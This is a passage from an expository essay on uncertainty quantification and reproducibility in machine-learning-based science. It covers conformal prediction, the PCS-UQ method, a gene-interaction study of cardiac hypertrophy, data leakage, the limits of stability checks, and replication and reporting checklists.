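An interval can have known coverage if the analyst is predicting something that can later be observed. The standard method is *conformal prediction*, which turns any model's predictions into intervals using the model's past errors. In its simplest form, *split conformal prediction*, the analyst trains a model on half the data and measures its errors on the other half. If 90% of the errors in predicting house prices are below $40,000, the interval for a new house is the predicted price plus or minus $40,000.

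The guarantee requires only that the new house and the calibration houses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The new house's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the others, so the interval contains the price about 90% of the time, however bad the model is. But a bad model makes the intervals wide. The intervals also have the same width for every house, so they may be too wide for cottages and too narrow for mansions while still containing the price 90% of the time overall.

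Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *PCS-UQ*, developed an alternative based on the PCS framework (UQ stands for uncertainty quantification). For a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. Train several kinds of model on part of the data and keep the best k, judged by their error on the rest.
2. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples of the whole dataset and train the chosen models on each.
3. For each house in the data, collect the predictions of the models whose bootstrap sample left it out. Note the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles.
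4. Stretch all these intervals around their medians by the same factor γ, just enough for 90% of the known prices to fall inside.
5. For a new house, use the predictions of all the models and stretch their interval by the same γ.

The calibration in step 4 is necessary because the spread of the bootstrap models' predictions mostly reflects uncertainty about the typical price of such a house, while actual prices also vary around the typical price. Suppose the median prediction for a new house is $300,000, the percentiles are $290,000 and $320,000, and γ is 3. The interval runs from $300,000 − 3 × $10,000 = $270,000 to $300,000 + 3 × $20,000 = $360,000. Houses whose predictions vary more across the models get wider intervals.

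Agarwal and colleagues compared this with three conformal methods on 17 datasets. *Studentized* conformal prediction trains a second model to predict how large the errors will be. The *jackknife+-after-bootstrap* averages bootstrap models and adds a margin based on their errors.

| Method | Coverage on the 17 datasets | How much shorter the PCS intervals were |
|---|---|---|
| PCS-UQ | 90.2–92.0% | – |
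| Split conformal | 89.2–91.4% | 10–20% |
| Studentized conformal | 89.4–91.2% | 10–20% |
| Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | 89.8–91.9% | 5% |

The PCS method picked the best model for each dataset, while each conformal method used one type of model throughout. Agarwal and colleagues chose these types with hindsight, because they gave the shortest intervals on average across the test data, but a single type can't be the best for every dataset. Some of the difference in interval width may therefore come from better model choice rather than from how the intervals are built.

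The evidence for stretching is clearer. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on Miami house prices by replacing the factor γ with a fixed margin and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. The fixed-margin intervals fell short of 90% coverage for houses larger than 2,850 square feet, while the stretched intervals reached it.

These tests cover only part of the PCS framework. Agarwal and colleagues set k to 1, because adding weaker models made the intervals wider, and they chose datasets without missing values. They therefore measured coverage under resampling with one type of model, but not under different cleaning rules. Their mathematical guarantee applies to a modified version of the method that calibrates on separate data. Calibration also requires known answers. A hospital can check predicted relapses against actual ones, but nobody can check a drug's estimated effect this way, because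 the true effect is never observed.

Computing time also rises with the size of the model. For an image classifier with 100 categories, the full method with 100 bootstrap samples took 350 minutes, compared with about two for conformal prediction. The full method left an average of 3.7 possible categories per image, compared with 6.5 for the best conformal method. A shortcut that trains one network and adds random noise to its weights left 4.2 and took three minutes.

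### Interacting genes in heart-muscle disease

Nobody can calibrate an interval for a scientific finding, so the best check is an experiment. *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) used the PCS framework to look for pairs of genes that jointly affect heart muscle thickness. Two genes interact if the effect of changing both differs from the sum of the effects of changing each alone. With 15 million genetic variants, there are about 10¹⁴ possible pairs, far too many to test one by one.

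The team had heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. It narrowed down the candidates in four stages:

1. Two standard programs ranked the variants by how strongly each one alone was associated with the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. The researchers combined the top 1,000 from each, which left 1,405 variants.
2. They compared only people with a very high or very low heart mass. Because the cutoff was arbitrary, they repeated the analysis with the top and bottom 15%, 20% and 25%.
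3. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict which group a person belonged to. After each round they grew the forest again, giving more weight to the variants that had been most useful. This stabilizes the trees' decisions.
4. They looked for variants that often appeared together along the same path through a tree, grouped them by their location in the genome, and ranked the groups with a score based on stability and a permutation test. They kept those that were stable at all three cutoffs.

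The prediction check in the third stage was easy to pass. The forest was right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though it did better than the other methods the team tried. Such weak predictions are unsurprising because common variants usually have tiny effects, but they mean that chance could have greatly affected the ranking.

Three interactions remained, all involving the gene CCDC141. Its partners were IGF1R, TTN, and a region near the gene TNKS, with IGF1R ranked highest. None of the variants linked to IGF1R had been significant on its own in the standard analysis.

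For the laboratory test, the researchers grew heart-muscle cells from a healthy person and from a patient with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. They switched off single genes and pairs of genes and measured how much the cells shrank.

| Genes switched off | Reduction in median size, healthy cells | Reduction in median size, diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| CCDC141 | none | 3.2% |
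| IGF1R | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| CCDC141 and IGF1R | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| CCDC141 and TTN | 5.8% | 3.3% |

The interaction with IGF1R is clear in the healthy cells. Switching off CCDC141 alone had no effect, but it added 2.7 percentage points when IGF1R was also off. In the diseased cells, the two separate effects add up to the joint effect (3.2 + 5.3 = 8.5), so the medians show no interaction. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report a statistically significant interaction for both gene pairs in both types of cell. They also found that switching off two genes shrank large cells more than small ones, but switching off one gene did not.

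The experiment supports the top-ranked pair, at least in healthy cells, and shows that CCDC141 and IGF1R both influence cell size. It is weaker evidence for the ranking method, because the team did not test the third pair or any pair that the method had ranked low. Without low-ranked pairs for comparison, the experiment can't show whether pairs chosen by stability interact more often than other pairs of heart-muscle genes.

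## Which reproducibility failures stability checks catch and miss

Political scientists try to predict civil wars from facts such as a country's wealth and form of government. Several papers in leading journals reported that complex machine-learning models do this much better than *logistic regression*, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, checked 12 papers on the subject that had shared their complete code and data. They found errors in four, which were exactly the four that claimed an advantage for complex models. With the errors corrected, complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (The *AUC* is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random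 case where war broke out than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.)

Another of the 12 papers reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of war. When Kapoor and Narayanan resampled the test data, the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four other models was not significant. Resampling would not have exposed the errors in the other four papers, because every resample would have contained them.

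### Reruns measure variance and repeat bias

Suppose researchers could repeat a study many times. The average squared error of its result, such as a reported AUC, would split into two parts:

average of (result − truth)² = (average result − truth)² + average of (result − average result)²

The average squared error of a result is its squared bias plus its variance. Reruns show how much the results vary but not what the true value is, so they can only reveal the variance. If a model's true AUC is 0.70, a mistake in the analysis adds 0.15 to the reported score, and the score has a standard deviation of 0.01, then the average squared error is 0.0225 + 0.0001, and a stability check detects only the 0.0001, which is less than half a percent of the total.

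A constant estimator is the extreme case of stability without accuracy. A program that reports a relapse rate of 20%, regardless of the data, has no variance, but if the true rate is 35%, every run is off by 15 percentage points.

Allen and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which a linear model fits the data badly but the Lasso still selects the same variables consistently. Suppose again that blood pressure is dangerous when it is too high or too low, and that patients with abnormal pressure visit the clinic more often. A straight line can't represent a risk that rises at both extremes, so on nearly every subsample the Lasso leaves out blood pressure and selects the number of visits instead, although the visits do no harm. Resampling can't correct this mistake, but switching to decision trees probably would. Clusters can also be stable but uninformative. The breast tumour clusters,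 for example, stayed fairly similar across reruns but did not match the known classes.

### Which failures show up in reruns

In the table, "ordinary reruns" means resampling the data and changing the seed while leaving the rest of the analysis alone.

| Cause of failure | Ordinary reruns | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing code or data | Outsiders can't do them | An attempt to repeat the analysis from the raw data |
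| Favourable seed | Expose it | New seeds |
| Favourable split | Expose it if the split changes too | New random splits |
| Baseline tuned less than the new method | Repeat it | Equal tuning effort for every method |
| Leakage | Usually repeat it | A different boundary between training and test data, or removal of a suspect variable |
| Biased or mislabelled data | Repeat it | Independent relabelling of a sample, or data collected in another way |
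| Changed conditions of use | Don't test for it | Data from another place or a later time |

Papers often lack the materials needed to reproduce their results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a programme that checked published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. Data were available for only 24% of 600 papers. When authors had shared both data and code, 91% of results came out at least approximately the same, compared with only 38% when researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

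Even when data are shared, they may not include the raw data. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report on 64 recent articles in a leading psychology journal. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28.4% from the raw data. A stability check that starts from the final dataset would miss failures that appear only when starting from the raw data, since it takes the cleaning and exclusions as given.

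Reruns work best at catching results that depend on the random seed or the data split, provided there are enough of them. In *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025), a new resampling method seemed to have a consistent effect on several datasets across three seeds, but with 100 seeds the effect was close to zero. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) changed only how the participants were divided into five blocks. On one dataset, the AUC ranged from about 0.62 to 0.82 across six divisions, so a team that used only one division could have reported either a good model or a nearly useless one by chance.

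Cross-validation estimates this variation poorly. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, split more than 1,800 datasets in half, calculated the usual 95% interval from five blocks of one half, and compared it with the AUC on the other half. The intervals contained that AUC only 55% of the time. Because the AUC on the other half is also noisy, even correct intervals would have contained it only about 83% of the time, but this explains only about 12 points of the 40-point shortfall. The usual formula treats the blocks as independent, although the models share most of their training data.

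Unequal tuning is harder to notice. Roth compared the best of ten model settings, chosen by their scores on the test data, with one setting picked at random from the same ten. The best setting scored 0.040 higher on average. A new method can therefore appear to beat an equally good older one by about that much if researchers try ten settings of the new method and only one of the old. Changing the seed may not reveal the problem, because both models may keep their scores. The remedy is to include the older method's settings among the perturbations and search them as thoroughly as the new method's.

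Reruns also repeat errors in the data. If a hospital learns of a relapse only when the patient returns there, relapsed patients who go elsewhere count as healthy in every resample. Ten of the 22 reviews that Kapoor and Narayanan collected reported data-quality problems, such as an outcome variable that poorly represents what researchers want to predict.

### Leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between the predictors and the outcome that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship does not hold in the situation the scientific claim is about, so the model usually looks better than it is. They distinguish eight types, and the last column gives a change to the analysis that would reveal each one.

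| Type | Example | Revealing change |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | Scoring a model on its training data | Score it on new cases |
| Joint preprocessing | Filling in missing values with training and test data together | Use the training data only |
| Joint variable selection | Choosing genes on all patients, then splitting | Choose them within the training data |
| Duplicates | The same record in both parts | Remove the copies |
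| Illegitimate variables | Predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs | Drop the variable |
| Temporal leakage | Training on later data than the test data | Split by date |
| Dependent samples | Scans of one patient in both parts | Split by patient |
| Biased test sample | Leaving out borderline cases of autism | Include them |

In the civil-war papers, one team filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others wrongly reused a dataset with values already filled in, and the fourth used variables that stood in for the outcome.

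The 22 reviews covered 17 fields and found errors in 294 papers, with leakage in every field. By May 2024, the researchers' running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These are counts of known cases, so they don't show how common leakage is. In the reviews that state how many papers they examined, the share with errors ranges from 18 of 122 (brain imaging) to 17 of 17 (satellite imaging). In a later article, Normal Tech's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the researchers call the total a vast underestimate. Most of the affected fields are medical, which they attribute to closer scrutiny. Many reviewers also read only the papers, not the code, which may contain more errors.

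### Why a leaked result looks stable

Suppose a dataset holds ten scans of each patient and the analyst puts a random 20% of the scans in the test set. For any test scan, the chance that all nine other scans of that patient are also in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Almost every random split therefore tests the model on patients whose other scans were in its training data, so repeating the split, even a thousand times, would keep producing inflated scores.

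Leakage can even make a result more stable. If one variable is almost a copy of the outcome, the Lasso will select it on every half-sample, giving it a selection frequency of 1. Test scores also vary less when leakage lowers the error rate. With 1,000 independent test cases, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points for an error rate of 30%, but only 0.4 for an error rate of 2%. Prediction screening makes the problem worse, because models with leakage predict best and the screening may remove those without it.

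Stability checks do catch some leaks. If an analyst uses all 50 patients, including the test patients, to pick the best of 5,000 irrelevant genes, the strongest will correlate with the outcome at about 0.5 by chance. Accuracy on the test patients will look good, but the selected genes will change from one resample to the next. Shuffling the outcomes and repeating the whole analysis, including gene selection, would also expose the error, because accuracy would stay above chance. It wouldn't expose the leak from the blood-pressure drugs, because shuffling breaks their link with the diagnosis.

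Roth measured how much various mistakes matter by running the same analysis with and without each one. The table shows the average gain in AUC at different dataset sizes. (The last column comes from a smaller group of large datasets.)

| Mistake | 50 rows | 500 rows | 2,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling variables using all the data | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Choosing the best settings on the test data | 0.115 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
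| Reporting the best of ten seeds | 0.137 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.005 |
| Copying rare cases before splitting | 0.247 | 0.109 | 0.069 | – |

Rescaling hardly matters because it uses only averages and spreads, not the outcome. Preprocessing that uses the outcome is riskier. Replacing each category with its average outcome, test cases included, raised the AUC by 0.021. Some of the gain from choosing settings is real, since the best setting is often better than a random one. These results are averages over ordinary tables of data, and the civil-war papers show that preprocessing training and test data together can overturn a finding in a particular dataset.

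Random cross-validation can't serve as a leak-free baseline for measuring temporal leakage, because it also mixes past and future data. Roth therefore ran a separate experiment on 14 datasets with real dates and found an average effect of 0.023.

### Unstable findings that are true

Stability checks can also reject a correct finding, for example when several descriptions fit the data equally well. If two genes are nearly identical, a method may select gene A in some runs and gene B in others. "Gene A matters" and "gene B matters" may then each fail the check, while "at least one of them matters" passes easily. Selecting clusters of genes or sets of models avoids this problem.

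The other reason is that weak effects can disappear in the smaller subsamples, a loss that Yu accepts for the sake of caution.

A simple calculation shows what the caution costs. Suppose a study tests 1,000 genes, of which ten have a real effect three standard errors in size. The analyst can accept every gene that is significant at the 5% level in the full data, or only those that are significant in most half-samples. With a normal approximation, the expected results are:

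| Rule | Real effects found, out of 10 | False findings |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in the full data | 8.5 | 49.5 |
| Significant in at least 60% of half-samples | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| Significant in at least 90% of half-samples | 1.5 | 0.05 |

The 60% rule supports Yu's case, because it removes about 47 false findings and loses fewer than four real ones. The 90% rule removes only two or three more false findings and loses most of the real effects. In this example, a stricter significance test could do everything that resampling does. The 60% rule is equivalent to requiring an effect of about 3.03 standard errors in the full data instead of 1.96.

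### Does stability predict success on new data?

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, which studied published claims in social science rather than trained models. It measured whether results could be reproduced, whether they held up under other reasonable analyses of the same data (Aczel and colleagues), and whether they replicated in new data. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three pairs of measures. Even at 0.30, one measure would account for only 9% of the variation in another. Economics had nearly the highest reproduction rate (0.70) but the lowest replication rate (0.43), while education had the lowest reproduction rate (0.25) and the highest replication rate (0.63).

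The true relationships may be stronger than the measured ones, because each measure is noisy. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) showed that one original study and one replication of typical size often aren't enough to determine whether the replication succeeded. The robustness tests also left out many papers whose results the team couldn't reproduce, which distorts the correlation between robustness and reproducibility.

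Effect sizes show the same pattern. In the reanalyses of the original data, the median effect was about a fifth smaller than in the published papers. In replications with new data, effects were less than half their original size, and only 49% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion. The two sets of papers differ, but one would expect this contrast if many original samples overstated the effect by chance, since reanalyzing a sample does not remove its overstatement.

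Evidence from machine learning is thinner. In simulated data, *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* found that the sensitivity of random forests to the choice of variables helped explain how much they overfitted, beyond what their sensitivity to training examples explained. That concerns new cases from the same source. *Structured Screen-and-Select for Ultra-High-Dimensional Variable Selection* (2026) tested cancer survival models on patients from a separate study. Its main method had selected one gene in four of five training sets and, combined with clinical variables, had given the best ranking of patients in the original data. In the new patients another method came first, and its score of 0.672 barely beat the 0.668 from clinical variables alone. (The score is the share of pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order.)

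A new hospital may differ from the original in its laboratories and record-keeping as well as its patients. A review, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, reports that the AUC often fell by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in outside groups of patients. Most developers don't test for this drop. Of 169 studies on chronic kidney disease in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 136 had no clear independent test of any kind, and only four used an independent outside dataset. Passing one outside test isn't conclusive, because *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) showed with six groups of patients that a model can pass when the new group happens to resemble the old one.

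### What authors have to report

Since reruns can't detect most leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a *model info sheet* to argue that their work has none. In answering its 21 questions, researchers have to justify their claims that the training and test data are properly separated, that every variable is legitimate, and that the test data come from the population the claim is about. Filling in the sheets would have exposed the leaks in all four civil-war papers. But a wrong answer can give false reassurance, and nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

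Princeton University's *REFORMS*, a broader checklist agreed on by 19 researchers from several disciplines, also asks authors to state the decisions they made in designing the study. The checklist can't depend on promises to share data later. *REFORMS* cites a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had pledged to provide data on request, and 93% of those authors did not provide it.

In 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a submission checklist that asks whether authors report error bars and which source of variation these cover, such as the data split or the starting weights. Error bars help readers spot a result that depends on a favourable seed, but if data leakage has inflated the score, the error bars are just as misleading. Peer review doesn't reliably catch leakage either. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer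 paper in *Nature* that was cited over 600 times before anyone found the leakage.
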